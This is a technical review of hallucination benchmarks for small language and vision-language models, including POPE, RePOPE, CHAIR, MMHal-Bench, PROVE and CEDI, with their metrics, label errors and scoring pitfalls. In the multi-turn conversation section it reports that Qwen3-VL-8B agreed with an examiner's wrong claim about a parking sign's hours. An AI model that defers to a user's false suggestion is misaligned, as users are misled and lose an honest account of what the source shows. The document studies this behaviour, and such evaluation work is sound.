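Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of 4% on the closed-book AA-Omniscience v1.1, the lowest on the leaderboard. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) attributes part of the model's gains on Artificial Analysis' overall index, where it matches GPT-6 Astra, to fewer hallucinations. The 4% rate means that Argon answered at most 4% of the questions wrongly. The share of its summaries containing an unsupported statement is a different measure and could easily be several times higher.

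Very small models can reach such rates too. On an earlier edition of the board, Artificial Analysis gave the lowest rate, 1%, to MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters. A model that size can't store many facts about law or medicine, so it must have declined most of the questions. Declining is honest and better than inventing answers, but the low rate does little to predict whether the model would get the stall's opening hours right in a summary of the market notice.

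The tasks also differ in length. A closed-book answer usually makes one claim, while a summary may make twenty, and on both Vectara's board and the FACTS grounding test a single unsupported claim can fail the whole summary. A 10% rate in summarization therefore reflects a much lower error rate per claim than a 10% rate on closed-book questions.

### Questions about a supplied text

Question answering can also test faithfulness if the model is given a text that contains the answer. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (Thoresen and Smart, 2026) tests five open-weight models this way in four languages. Two of them, the text-only Qwen3-0.6B and the VLM Gemma 3 12B, are within the 12-billion-parameter limit. The questions come from MultiWikiQA, which pairs Wikipedia articles with questions whose answers appear word for word in the article. The test has no images, so Gemma again uses only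 its language model.

The researchers needed a judge that could work in languages such as Icelandic, which have little labelled hallucination data. They made training data by having GPT-5 mini insert false facts, dates or numbers into correct answers, mostly in subtle ways, and mark what it had changed. For each language they then trained a small classifier, with 140 million parameters, on 4,000 questions, each with a true and a false answer. The classifier labels every token of an answer as supported or unsupported. On held-out examples of the same kind, it labelled about 90% of tokens correctly in Danish and German, the only languages for which the paper gives figures.

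The table shows the share of answers in which the classifier flagged at least one token. Each model answered the same 1,000 test questions per language.

| Language | Qwen3-0.6B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3-14B | Cogito 32B | Cogito 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 3% |
| German | 17% | 6% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Danish | 52% | 13% | 12% | 9% | 8% |
| Icelandic | 60% | 27% | 26% | 18% | 19% |

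The smallest model's results worsen most outside English. On Vectara's old board, which used English documents, Qwen3-0.6B was less than a point behind Gemma 3 12B (3.7% to 2.8%). Here the gap is 4 points in English and 33 in Icelandic. An English leaderboard is therefore a poor guide to choosing a very small model for Danish or Icelandic documents. Size matters less among the larger models, and the one-point differences between Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-14B in three of the languages are too small to rank them.

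Hallucination rates are lower when measured by token than by answer. In Danish, the classifier flagged 17% of Qwen3-0.6B's tokens, but it flagged at least one token in 52% of the model's answers. In Icelandic, the figures were 36% and 60%.

Thoresen and Smart warn that false alarms may inflate the rates, especially in languages with noisier training data. Cogito 32B's Icelandic rate of 18% puts a rough limit on this, since the rate could hardly be that low if the classifier wrongly flagged more than 18% of clean Icelandic answers. If the false alarm rate is exactly 18% for every model and the classifier misses nothing, the correction used earlier for imperfect judges gives true rates of about 51% for Qwen3-0.6B and 11% for Gemma 3 12B. False alarms could therefore explain most of Gemma's Icelandic rate, but not most of Qwen's unless the classifier is also much more likely to wrongly flag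 Qwen's style of writing.

It might be, since an answer with more tokens has more chances to be flagged. Answers in less common languages have the same problem, because models split their words into more tokens. The researchers also tested the classifier on errors that GPT-5 mini had inserted, and a 0.6B model that is weak in Icelandic may make quite different errors, such as garbled words.

Another weakness is that the passages come from Wikipedia, which most language models were trained on. A model could answer from its training data, without using the passage, and still match it. The test would detect this only if the passage differed from what the model had learned, for example if someone had changed the dates in the article.

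## POPE, which asks whether an object is in the image

POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) tests for object hallucination by asking a VLM yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduced the test, and developers still report POPE scores for new small models. Unlike the Vectara and AA-Omniscience tests, POPE uses the image encoder. The usual POPE score mixes invented objects with missed ones, so two models with nearly the same score can differ several-fold in how often they say an absent object is present.

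### Choosing the absent objects

Li and colleagues took 500 photographs from COCO, a public collection in which people labelled every object belonging to 80 everyday categories. For each photograph they wrote six questions, three about objects in the image and three about absent objects. They chose the absent objects in three ways, which gives three versions of the test with 3,000 questions each.

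| Version | Absent objects | Possible question about the street stall |
|---|---|---|
| Random | any category not in the photo | Is there a snowboard? |
| Popular | the most common categories in the collection | Is there a person? |
| Adversarial | categories that most often appear with what is in the photo | Is there a banana? |

All three versions use the same photographs and the same questions about present objects, so any gap between a model's scores on them comes from wrong "yes" answers. In results from *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025), InternVL2.5-8B, a small VLM, wrongly answered "yes" for 3% of the absent objects in the random version, 15% in the popular version and 23% in the adversarial version.

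The adversarial version is the hardest because the usual contents of the scene suggest the wrong answer. Fruit stalls don't normally have snowboards, so a model that relied only on what usually appears in such a scene would still correctly answer "no" when asked about one. But bananas often lie next to oranges, so the same model would wrongly answer "yes" when asked about bananas. Li and colleagues had already found this pattern in captions from four models, where about half of the invented objects were among the ten most common in COCO. In photographs with a dining table, more than half of the invented objects were among the ten that most often appear with one.

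### From answers to a score

Let TP and FP be the numbers of right and wrong "yes" answers, and TN and FN the numbers of right and wrong "no" answers. Then

accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + TN + FN)

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

share of "yes" = (TP + FP) / (TP + FP + TN + FN)

Precision is the share of "yes" answers that are right, and recall is the share of present objects that the model finds. F1 combines the two and is POPE's main measure.

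A model that always answers "yes" gets all 1,500 questions about present objects right and all 1,500 about absent objects wrong. Its accuracy and precision are 50%, its recall is 100%, and its F1 is 3,000/4,500, or 67%. One of the 2023 models, MultiModal-GPT, had exactly these scores on the popular and adversarial versions. A model that always answers "no" also has an accuracy of 50%, but its F1 is 0, even though it never says that an absent object is present. An F1 of 70% is therefore barely better than the score for answering "yes" every time without using the image, and the share of "yes" answers helps show whether a model is doing this.

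The 67% floor also weakens one of the arguments for POPE. Li and colleagues asked the questions in four wordings and found that the F1 of LLaVA, an early open-weight VLM, hardly changed, which they took as a sign that the test is stable. But all four scores were between 66.7% and 68.7%, so LLaVA was probably answering "yes" to nearly everything, whatever the wording. A model that used the image more might have been more sensitive to the wording.

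Later models can also score close to chance. In *Cure or Poison?* (2025), researchers printed the question inside the image. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy dropped from 84% to 55%, and it answered "yes" 99% of the time, but Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy rose from 80.2% to 84.3%.

### Which errors are hallucinations

Only a wrong "yes" is an object hallucination. A wrong "no" also contradicts the image, but the model has missed an object, not invented one. Subtracting accuracy from 100% adds the two errors together. The rate that best fits the definition of object hallucination is the share of absent objects that the model affirms, here called the false-yes rate:

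false-yes rate = FP / (FP + TN)

Neuhaus and Hein's results for two small models on the adversarial version show how much this matters.

| | InternVL2.5-8B | PaliGemma-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong "yes", out of 1,500 | 346 | 78 |
| Wrong "no", out of 1,500 | 119 | 340 |
| F1 | 85.6% | 84.7% |
| 100% minus accuracy | 15.5% | 13.9% |
| False-yes rate | 23.1% | 5.2% |

InternVL has the better F1 but answers "yes" for absent objects more than four times as often. It misses far fewer of the objects that are there, so it might be the better choice for finding every photo of a bicycle in an archive.

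A model's false-yes rate can also be much lower than 100% minus its overall score. *Pseudocode-Guided Structured Reasoning for Automating Reliable Inference in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds a reasoning method to Qwen2-VL-2B and reports an overall score of 88.5 on POPE, with a precision of 98.1% and a recall of 78.8%. For 1,500 present and 1,500 absent objects, that precision and recall imply about 318 missed objects and only 23 invented ones. The false-yes rate is therefore about 1.5%, not the 11.5% someone might infer from the overall score.

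Answering a question about an object is a different task from describing a photo. Li and colleagues checked whether models' answers agreed with their captions. InstructBLIP answered "no" for 1,303 objects and mentioned none of them in its captions, and MiniGPT-4 mentioned 5 of the 1,445 for which it answered "no". This agreement is encouraging, although a short caption leaves out most objects anyway. POPE also tests only whether an object is present, not its colour, number or position.

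### What small VLMs score

The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) gives a POPE score of 89.0 for LFM2-VL-3B and describes this as a low object hallucination rate. Liquid AI's newer LFM2.5-VL-3B scores 88.7. *InternVL3.5* (2025) uses POPE as one of three hallucination tests. Across the three, the 2B model scores 2.6 points higher overall than its predecessor, while the 14B and 241B models score slightly lower than theirs.

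Scores this close are weak evidence of which model hallucinates less. With 3,000 questions, a score near 89% has a margin of error of about one point either way, and the real margin is probably wider because six questions share each photograph. The 0.3-point gap between the two Liquid AI models could easily be due to chance.

Even a precisely measured F1 near 89% would not mean a low hallucination rate. Four of the 17 models that Neuhaus and Hein tested had an average F1 of 88.7% or 88.8% over the three versions. InternVL2.5-78B answered yes for 4% of absent objects, Ovis2-1B and LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna for 10% each, and InternVL2.5-26B-MPO for 21%. This false-yes rate still separates models well, and developers could publish it with no extra work.

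The harder versions also separate models better than the random one. *SAVAA* (2026) tests three small VLMs under the same conditions, averaging over three image collections. On the random version, Qwen3-VL-8B has an F1 score of 93.1% and InternVL3.5-8B has 91.1%. On the popular version, their scores are 88.8% and 84.4%. Both models find nearly the same share of present objects, so the wider gap comes from wrong "yes" answers. Their precision and recall on the popular version imply false-yes rates of about 14% for Qwen and 27% for InternVL.

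Scores from different papers are much harder to compare. For Qwen3-VL-8B, *Learning to Look* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an F1 of 88.0% on 500 questions, while *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports an accuracy of 97% on 300. "POPE" can also mean an extended set of 27,000 questions, which *Mask What Matters* (2026) describes as covering COCO and two other collections, A-OKVQA and GQA. In *Vision-Language Introspection* (2026), Qwen3-VL with one decoding method correctly answers 90.9% of the questions on COCO, 86.9% on A-OKVQA and 83.5% on GQA. Changing only the photographs can therefore affect a score more than switching between two good small models.

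### How software can create a "yes" bias

To decide whether the model answered yes or no, the harness can search the written answer for either word or compare the scores the model gives to particular tokens. Jayakumar and Thilak (2026), in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, found that comparing token scores can give badly wrong results.

LLaVA-1.5-7B's vocabulary contains several tokens for each word, with and without a capital letter and with and without a space in front. In a test of 9,000 answers, the model always used the capitalised forms with a space. One way of reading its answers instead compares the lower-case forms without a space. On POPE's adversarial version, this method turned 924 of the model's 1,644 "no" answers into "yes".

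| LLaVA-1.5-7B, adversarial version | Tokens the model writes | Two tokens it never writes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong "yes", out of 1,500 | 182 | 842 |
| Wrong "no", out of 1,500 | 326 | 62 |
| Share of "yes" | 45% | 76% |
| F1 | 82.2% | 76.1% |
| False-yes rate | 12% | 56% |

The model's answers are the same in both columns, but the faulty rule more than quadruples the false-yes rate. F1 falls by only 6 points because the rule also counts many missed objects as hits.

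It is unclear how many published scores have this problem. Jayakumar and Thilak surveyed six papers that try to reduce hallucination in the same LLaVA model, and none stated how it read the answers. The papers' adversarial F1 scores for the unmodified model ranged from 73.5% to 82.1%. Differences in numerical precision, prompts or decoding could also explain the range. Five of the six reported improvements smaller than the 6 points that the reading rule alone can produce.

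Applying LLaVA's token numbers to other models can be even worse. One such rule gave Qwen2-VL-7B an F1 of 0, compared with 84.6% on the adversarial version when the software looked up the right tokens in Qwen's own vocabulary. Searching the text can also fail. It gave InstructBLIP exactly 66.7%, the score for always answering "yes". An F1 of 0 or 66.7% is a good reason to check the software before attributing the score to the model.

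### Correcting the labels

POPE takes its reference answers from COCO's labels, some of which are wrong. For RePOPE, two people reexamined all 500 photographs and agreed on whether each object was present, absent or ambiguous.

| Original label | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| "No" | 1.7% | 4.3% |

Most of the errors are therefore objects that COCO lists but the photo doesn't contain. For example, COCO's annotators had labelled a scooter as a motorcycle and parsley as broccoli. They had also missed objects that were in the photo, such as people in the background and a sliver of carrot in coleslaw. Other questions were ambiguous, such as whether a teddy bear counts as a bear. Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous questions, which left about 2,700 questions in each version.

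The table lists the small models whose names include their size, with each model's average results over the three versions and its rank among all 17 models.

| Model | F1, old labels | F1, new labels | False-yes rate, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2-4B | 89.9% (3rd) | 94.2% (1st) | 5.4% |
| Ovis2-8B | 90.0% (2nd) | 94.1% (3rd) | 5.0% |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 87.4% (14th) | 92.9% (4th) | 2.9% |
| Ovis2-1B | 88.8% (9th) | 92.2% (6th) | 9.1% |
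| PaliGemma2-10B | 86.6% (16th) | 92.0% (8th) | 3.0% |
| Ovis2-2B | 89.4% (6th) | 91.8% (9th) | 10.0% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 89.7% (4th) | 91.1% (12th) | 13.1% |
| PaliGemma-3B | 85.7% (17th) | 90.7% (14th) | 3.4% |
| InternVL2.5-8B-MPO | 89.4% (5th) | 90.6% (15th) | 14.4% |

The old labels penalised cautious models. When PaliGemma2-3B correctly denied that a scooter was a motorcycle, POPE counted a missed object. With the new labels, its average number of misses falls from 305 to 117, and it climbs ten places. Partly because it answers "yes" less often, it also has the lowest false-yes rate of all 17 models, including some with more than 20 times as many parameters. It still misses about 10% of the objects that are present. Ovis2-4B is arguably the better model overall, since it misses only 5% and has a false-yes rate of 5.4%.

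With the new labels, the number of wrong "yes" answers on the random version nearly doubles for most models, because hallucinations like the motorcycle were previously scored as correct. The number falls slightly on the adversarial version, where objects labelled absent were more often present or ambiguous. This makes sense, because an object that usually appears with the others in an image is more likely to be there unnoticed.

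When a system is very accurate, wrong labels can account for more of its apparent errors than wrong answers do. *SpecLook* (2026) describes a system that answers some POPE questions after a single view of the image. Under the original labels, 234 of these answers were counted as wrong. Under RePOPE's revised labels, 137 of the 234 are correct, 41 concern ambiguous questions, and 56 are clear errors.

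Neuhaus and Hein say that correcting the labels does little to make the test harder, because many models still get over 90% right on both present and absent objects. They recommend adding tests with more difficult absent objects.

### Testing without the image

A high score on a visual benchmark doesn't always require vision. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested frontier models on six benchmarks with and without the images. In every case, the model's accuracy without the images was more than half its accuracy with them.

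Lan and colleagues ran a similar test on seven open-weight VLMs, six of them small, and included POPE. With the images, accuracy was between 94% and 98%. Without them, it was 50% or 51% for every model except Gemma 3 12B, which reached 57%. Random guessing would score 50%, so POPE as a whole does need vision, even though a model that falls from 97% to 50% retains about 52% of its accuracy. Gemma's small advantage might come from guessing that common objects are present, although with only 300 questions it could partly be luck.

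Accuracy was still surprisingly high, at 76% to 81%, with three quarters of each image blacked out. This is partly reasonable, because the remaining quarter may show the object or enough of it to recognise. To test whether the models relied on the object itself, the researchers took questions whose correct answer was "yes" and edited the object out of the image in three ways. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for five small models.

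| Model | Original | Object blacked out | Box around it blacked out | Object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93% | 75% | 44% | 27% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99% | 94% | 84% | 34% |
| InternVL3-8B | 97% | 80% | 57% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96% | 83% | 59% | 50% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% |

The second column is weak evidence of hallucination, because blacking out a baseball glove leaves a glove-shaped patch on the player's hand. In the more convincing last column, an image editor replaced the object with something unrelated, so the answer should be "no" unless the photo contained a second such object. Gemma 3 12B still answered "yes" half the time. The surroundings evidently influence the answers a lot, which is the same weakness that the adversarial questions target. Size didn't help much here, as Qwen3-VL-32B answered "yes" 35% of the time, more than the 4B model.

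The researchers also offered "unknown" as a third answer. When given no image, six of the seven models never chose it, and InternVL3-8B chose it 11% of the time. Gemma 3 12B was one of those six, but it chose "unknown" for 78% of very noisy images, so it was able to use the option.

Accuracy without the image can't show whether a model invents objects, because always answering "yes" and always answering "no" both score 50%. Zhao and colleagues instead measured the share of "yes" answers. They paired each of 10,752 short descriptions of objects with the right photo, a wrong photo or no photo. They also trained Qwen3-VL-8B further in two ways. One used ordinary questions about images, and the other added a task in which the model must work out where in a full photo a given part came from.

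| Model | "Yes" without image | "Yes" with right photo | "Yes" with wrong photo | POPE F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.5% | 93.3% | 15.6% | 88.0% |
| after ordinary training | 31.2% | 94.9% | 17.0% | 88.5% |
| after training with the added task | 0.8% | 94.1% | 15.1% | 88.5% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 42.9% | 88.2% | 12.2% | not tested |

Ordinary training made Qwen far more likely to say an object was present when it had no image, but its POPE score barely changed, so a developer who checked only POPE would have missed the difference. Qwen's answers when given the wrong photo also barely changed. Gemma 4 12B did slightly better than Qwen with wrong photos, despite doing much worse without an image. How often a model answers "yes" without an image is therefore a poor predictor of how often it invents objects in a real photo.

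The result without an image may also depend on how the researchers removed the image. They put a constant placeholder where the image vectors would go, which is unlike anything a user would send. Two older models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B, answered neither yes nor no to this input. Gemma 4 12B might behave differently if an app failed to attach the photo.

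## CHAIR and MMHal-Bench, which check what models write about images

Each POPE question covers one object, but people more often ask a VLM to describe a picture or answer an open question about it. Describing an image is like summarizing a text, in that a judge can check each statement against the source. This is harder with images because a program can't search a photo for a word like "bicycle". CHAIR compares a description with a list of the objects in the photo, and MMHal-Bench uses a language model to grade answers with the help of written notes. A small VLM can improve its score on both tests by writing less.

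### Counting absent objects

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which consists of two rates:

CHAIRs = captions that mention an absent object / all captions

CHAIRi = absent objects mentioned / all objects mentioned

CHAIR covers only COCO's 80 everyday object categories, which POPE also uses. The table applies CHAIR to three invented captions for the street stall photo, which shows oranges and lemons under a green awning and nobody behind the counter.

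| Caption | Objects CHAIR counts | Absent objects |
|---|---|---|
| Oranges and lemons on a street stall | orange | none |
| A woman sells oranges and bananas | person, orange, banana | person, banana |
| Oranges under a red awning, beside a set of scales | orange | none |

One of the three captions mentions an absent object, so CHAIRs is 33%. Two of the five objects mentioned are absent, so CHAIRi is 40%. Some researchers instead average the CHAIRi scores of individual captions, which gives 22% here.

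The third caption gets the awning's colour wrong and invents the scales, but CHAIR misses both errors. COCO has no category for awnings, scales or lemons, and CHAIR does not check colours, numbers or positions, so a caption that gets the number and position of the oranges wrong would still count as clean.

To find the objects, the software makes each word singular and looks it up in a list of synonyms that maps, for example, "player" to "person". It treats "hot dog" as one item so that it doesn't count a dog. An object counts as present if it appears in COCO's labels or in a human-written caption for the same photo. Rohrbach and colleagues found that using only one source produced false alarms. COCO labels dining tables but not coffee tables, which people also call tables, and people often leave objects out of their captions.

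They tested captioning systems that wrote one sentence per photo, and 7.4% to 17.7% of the captions mentioned an absent object. VLMs now write whole paragraphs. In *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering*, Jana, Mittal and Singh (2026) asked two older small VLMs to describe 500 COCO photos in detail. CHAIRs was 47.8% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 46.6% for Qwen-VL-Chat.

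Most of that increase comes from longer output. LLaVA's CHAIRi was 13.0%, close to the 12.6% of LRCN, one of the worst systems in the 2018 study. But LRCN's short captions mentioned few objects, so only 17.7% of them included an object that wasn't in the image.

The "s" in CHAIRs stands for "sentence". When every caption was one sentence long, dividing by captions or by sentences gave the same rate. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) still calls the rate sentence-level but divides by the number of captions. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions*, divide by the number of sentences. The two rates can differ widely for longer descriptions. Human checkers in the second study found hallucinations in 80% of InternVL3-8B's descriptions but in only 15% of the sentences.

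### Longer captions cover more and contain more errors

Jana and colleagues limit descriptions to 140 tokens, while *Not Blind but Silenced* allows 512 and words the request slightly differently, so CHAIR scores from the two papers aren't comparable. How the software picks tokens also affects the scores. LLaVA's CHAIRs rose from 47.8% to 56.6% when Jana and colleagues let it sample among likely tokens instead of always taking the most probable one.

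Jana and colleagues compared four methods meant to reduce hallucination by changing how LLaVA-1.5-7B generates text. Because shorter captions lower CHAIRs, they also reported recall, the share of objects in the photo that the caption mentions.

| Method | CHAIRs | CHAIRi | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | 13.0% | 78.9% |
| VDD-None | 56.8% | 16.6% | 81.8% |
| PAI | 44.3% | 12.6% | 75.0% |
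| SPIN | 43.2% | 14.4% | 73.7% |
| BRACS (their own) | 40.0% | 10.9% | 77.3% |

SPIN lowers CHAIRs, the share of captions that mention an absent object, mostly by making captions mention fewer objects. But a larger share of the objects they do mention are absent. BRACS lowers both rates and loses little recall.

BRACS strengthens the influence of the image whenever the model's attention to it drops. Jana and colleagues had sorted about 3,000 object words in LLaVA's captions by how strongly the model attended to the image when it wrote each one. In the group with the least attention, about 28% of the words named objects that weren't in the image, compared with 9% to 12% in the other groups. This fits the earlier explanation that habits learned from text take over when the image has little influence, although low attention could also mean that the object was hard to see.

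Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*, built a benchmark that measures coverage alongside hallucination. Its 1,004 images have labels for 337 kinds of object, including background ones such as floors and carpets. The request is "Describe this image." and

coverage = labelled objects mentioned / all objects labelled in the image

If the labels for the stall are oranges, lemons, crates, awning and counter, the caption "oranges for sale" covers 20% of them and "crates of oranges and lemons under an awning" covers 80%. Both get the same CHAIR score because neither mentions an absent object.

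| Model (2023) | Mentioned objects that are absent | Captions with an absent object | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | 5.5% | 23.6% | 49.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 7.8% | 36.4% | 51.0% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 8.8% | 38.2% | 52.2% |
| MiniGPT-4 7B | 13.6% | 65.3% | 63.0% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 21.6% | 76.1% | 50.1% |
| GPT-4V | 4.6% | 30.7% | 67.1% |

All of these except OpenAI's GPT-4V are small VLMs. Coverage and both error rates rise together from Qwen-VL to MiniGPT-4, but mPLUG-Owl did badly on every measure. A smaller share of the objects GPT-4V mentioned were absent from the image than for Qwen-VL, but more of its captions included at least one absent object because it mentioned many more objects. GPT-4V would be the better choice for someone who wants a full description, even though Qwen-VL has the lower per-caption error rate.

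A more direct test cut off the same models' descriptions at different lengths. As more of the text was included, coverage rose, and so did the share of descriptions that mentioned an object not in the image. These absent objects appeared mostly in the middle and later parts. Wang and colleagues suggest this may be because early mistakes lead to further ones. The models may also run out of obvious things to mention.

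AMBER checks colours, numbers and contact between objects only through yes-or-no questions, so the red awning would still not affect its caption scores. Its software can also count the colour in "an orange awning" as a fruit. The overall AMBER score averages CHAIR with the F1 score on the yes-or-no questions but leaves out coverage, so a model can still raise its score by describing less.

There may be no single right balance between completeness and correctness in captions. Rohrbach and colleagues cite research in which visually impaired people differed over which they preferred. Someone deciding whether to cross a road would presumably care more if a caption wrongly described a gap in the traffic than if it left out a bench.

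### Grading answers to open questions

MMHal-Bench covers more kinds of error than CHAIR. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduced its 96 questions about images, one for each combination of 12 topics and eight question types. The types include attributes, counting, spatial relations and objects that aren't there. In one example, LLaVA was asked whether the jam on a slice of bread was strawberry and said it was, although the bread had no jam.

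The original judge, GPT-4, could not see the images. It received the question, the model's answer, the names of things in the image and a human-written reference answer, and graded the model's answer from 0 to 6. Answers without hallucination get 3 or more, answers with hallucination get less than 3, and more informative answers get higher grades within each range. The hallucination rate is the share of answers graded below 3.

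| Model (2023) | Average grade | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | 2.10 | 58% |
| IDEFICS-9B | 1.89 | 64% |
| LLaVA-RLHF-7B | 2.05 | 68% |
| LLaVA-7B | 1.55 | 76% |
| LLaVA-13B | 1.11 | 84% |

These rates are high partly because Sun and colleagues chose questions that made LLaVA-13B hallucinate. That selection probably also explains why the 13B model did worse than the 7B one, so the table is poor evidence that larger models hallucinate more. The benchmark has only 96 questions, so small gaps between models are weak evidence of a real difference.

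Sun and colleagues acknowledge that short or evasive answers can get high scores. The answer "I can't tell from this picture" contains no hallucination, so it should get at least a 3, which is higher than any model's average grade in the table.

Not everyone calculates the rate in the same way. Li, Wang and colleagues convert the average grade into a percentage instead:

rate = 100 × (1 − average grade / 6)

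By this formula, InstructBLIP-7B has a hallucination rate of 65% and LLaVA-RLHF-7B has 66%, while the original method puts them ten points apart. The formula treats an uninformative answer as partly hallucinated, so a model that never hallucinated would have a rate of 50% if all its answers were uninformative and scored 3.

### What changes with the judge

Sun and colleagues reported that GPT-4 agreed with people in 94% of cases about whether an answer from LLaVA-13B or the much larger IDEFICS-80B contained a hallucination. That is good agreement, even though these models hallucinated so often that a judge that flagged every answer would have agreed with people roughly 70% of the time.

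The judge can wrongly penalize an answer that is more detailed than the judge's notes. *Trust but Verify*, by Prabhu, Purushwalkam and colleagues, describes a model that was asked how many people were in a picture. The model correctly answered that there were four, two adults and two children. GPT-4's notes gave only the number of people, so it marked the ages as false and graded the answer 1. A VLM that had answered just "four" would have avoided this penalty.

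Jana and colleagues have since changed the judge to GPT-4o, so their grades aren't directly comparable with those from 2023. Grades also vary somewhat when the judge stays the same. When Li, Wang and colleagues graded answers about 20 images three times, the converted rate averaged 33%, with a standard deviation of about 2 points between runs.

Different judges can also disagree about the same responses. Prabhu and colleagues had people rate how truthful four models' responses were, then correlated these ratings with scores from three language-model judges. The correlation was 0.20 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.30 for GPT-4o mini and 0.32 for Prometheus 2, a 7B model trained to evaluate other models. None of the three is a good substitute for human ratings, and switching judges could reorder models with similar scores.

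### Scoring helpfulness and truthfulness separately

PROVE, the benchmark in Prabhu and colleagues' paper, gives the judge much better notes and separates the two things that MMHal-Bench mixes. It starts with 5,000 images with human-written captions that average 136 words. Software turns each caption into a scene graph, a structured list of objects, their attributes and the relations between them. GPT-4o then writes questions and answers, each with a short program that looks up the answer in the graph. The researchers remove questions whose programs don't return the expected answer, along with ambiguous or trivial ones. This leaves 10,600 questions, such as what colour the planes on the concrete are.

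Another model breaks each VLM response into separate facts, and PROVE calculates

helpfulness = facts in the reference answer that the response contains / facts in the reference answer

truthfulness = facts in the response that the caption or image supports / facts in the response

The first score doesn't count facts already stated in the question. If someone asks how many puppies there are, "four labradoodle puppies" gets full marks on both scores, provided the caption or the image confirms the breed.

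| Model | Helpfulness | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 45.7% | 82.8% |
| InternVL2-2B | 52.2% | 83.7% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision (4B) | 51.7% | 86.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 50.5% | 87.3% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 52.6% | 84.9% |
| InternVL2-8B | 53.9% | 84.6% |
| Pixtral 12B | 52.1% | 86.8% |
| GPT-4o | 57.9% | 85.7% |

A more helpful model isn't necessarily a more truthful one. LLaVA-1.5-7B was the most truthful of all 12 models tested, but five of the other six small models were more helpful. InternVL2-8B was the most helpful small model, but four small models were more truthful. Prabhu and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, but the evidence for a general one is weak. The two scores had a correlation of about 0.1 across the 12 models, and a strict trade-off would make it clearly negative. Qwen2-VL-2B was the worst small model on both scores, while GPT-4o did well on both.

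Model size had a similarly uneven effect. InternVL2's helpfulness rose steadily from 52.2% at 2 billion parameters to 54.6% at 26 billion, but its truthfulness peaked at 8 billion and was lowest at 26 billion.

PROVE's scores agree with human judgments better than those of the three language-model judges do, with a correlation of 0.81 for helpfulness and 0.57 for truthfulness. Its truthfulness scores are still 11% too high on average. In one example, LLaVA's answer called some grey bricks white but scored 86 for truthfulness. Differences of two or three points between small models could easily come from scoring errors like this one.

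### Hallucinations in conversation

People often ask follow-up questions, and an early mistake can affect later answers. Li, Wang and colleagues test this with a system called CEDI. GPT-4o acts as an examiner and receives a scene graph of the image. It invents a user with a goal, such as finding a parking space, and questions the VLM over several turns. It can choose between four types of question:

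- regular questions about what is in the image
- follow-ups that ask the model to confirm or clarify an earlier answer
- questions about likely but absent things
- unanswerable questions, such as what the man is eating his cake with when there is no man

In one follow-up, the examiner suggested that a sign banned parking from 7 am to 7 pm and asked the model to double-check. The hours on the sign were 8 am to 2 pm, but Qwen3-VL-8B agreed with the examiner.

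Human annotators marked the hallucinations in these conversations and in ordinary image descriptions by the same models.

| | InternVL3-8B, descriptions | InternVL3-8B, conversations | LLaVA-1.5-7B, descriptions | LLaVA-1.5-7B, conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With at least one hallucination | 80% | 100% | 81% | 100% |
| Sentences with a hallucination | 15.0% | 26.6% | 18.3% | 38.3% |
| Hallucinations per description or conversation | 1.4 | 6.8 | 1.6 | 9.6 |
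| Hallucinations per 1,000 characters | 2.2 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 4.8 |

InternVL3 produced nearly five times as many hallucinations in a conversation as in a description, mainly because it wrote more. Its hallucinations per 1,000 characters rose by only about 22%, compared with 72% for LLaVA. The two models look almost equally reliable in descriptions but differ more clearly in conversations.

Including a model's earlier answers in its input also makes it less accurate. Without those answers, the models' hallucination rate (the share of mentioned objects that match nothing in the image's annotations) stayed between 21% and 25% after the first turns. With them, it started near 26%, rose to between 30% and 32% in the first third of the conversation and then levelled off at around 30%.

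CEDI's own grader turns the whole conversation into a scene graph and measures its distance from the correct graph as the number of changes needed to make them match. A lower distance is better, but missing details increase it as well as invented ones. The results below are for COCO images.

| Model | Distance from the correct graph | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | 69 | 24% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 79 | 23% |
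| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 91 | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 131 | 36% |

The small models that covered more of the image also had larger distances. Li, Wang and colleagues interpret a larger distance as more hallucination, but it isn't a rate, and a model that writes more has more chances to add to it. GPT-4o had a distance of 61 with 35% coverage, so high coverage doesn't have to come with a large distance.

### How well the older measures match human judgment

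Li, Wang and colleagues also checked whether automatic graders give worse scores to outputs in which people found more hallucinations. For each model, the table shows the correlation between the graders' scores and the human count across 50 images. OPERA is a method meant to reduce LLaVA's hallucinations.

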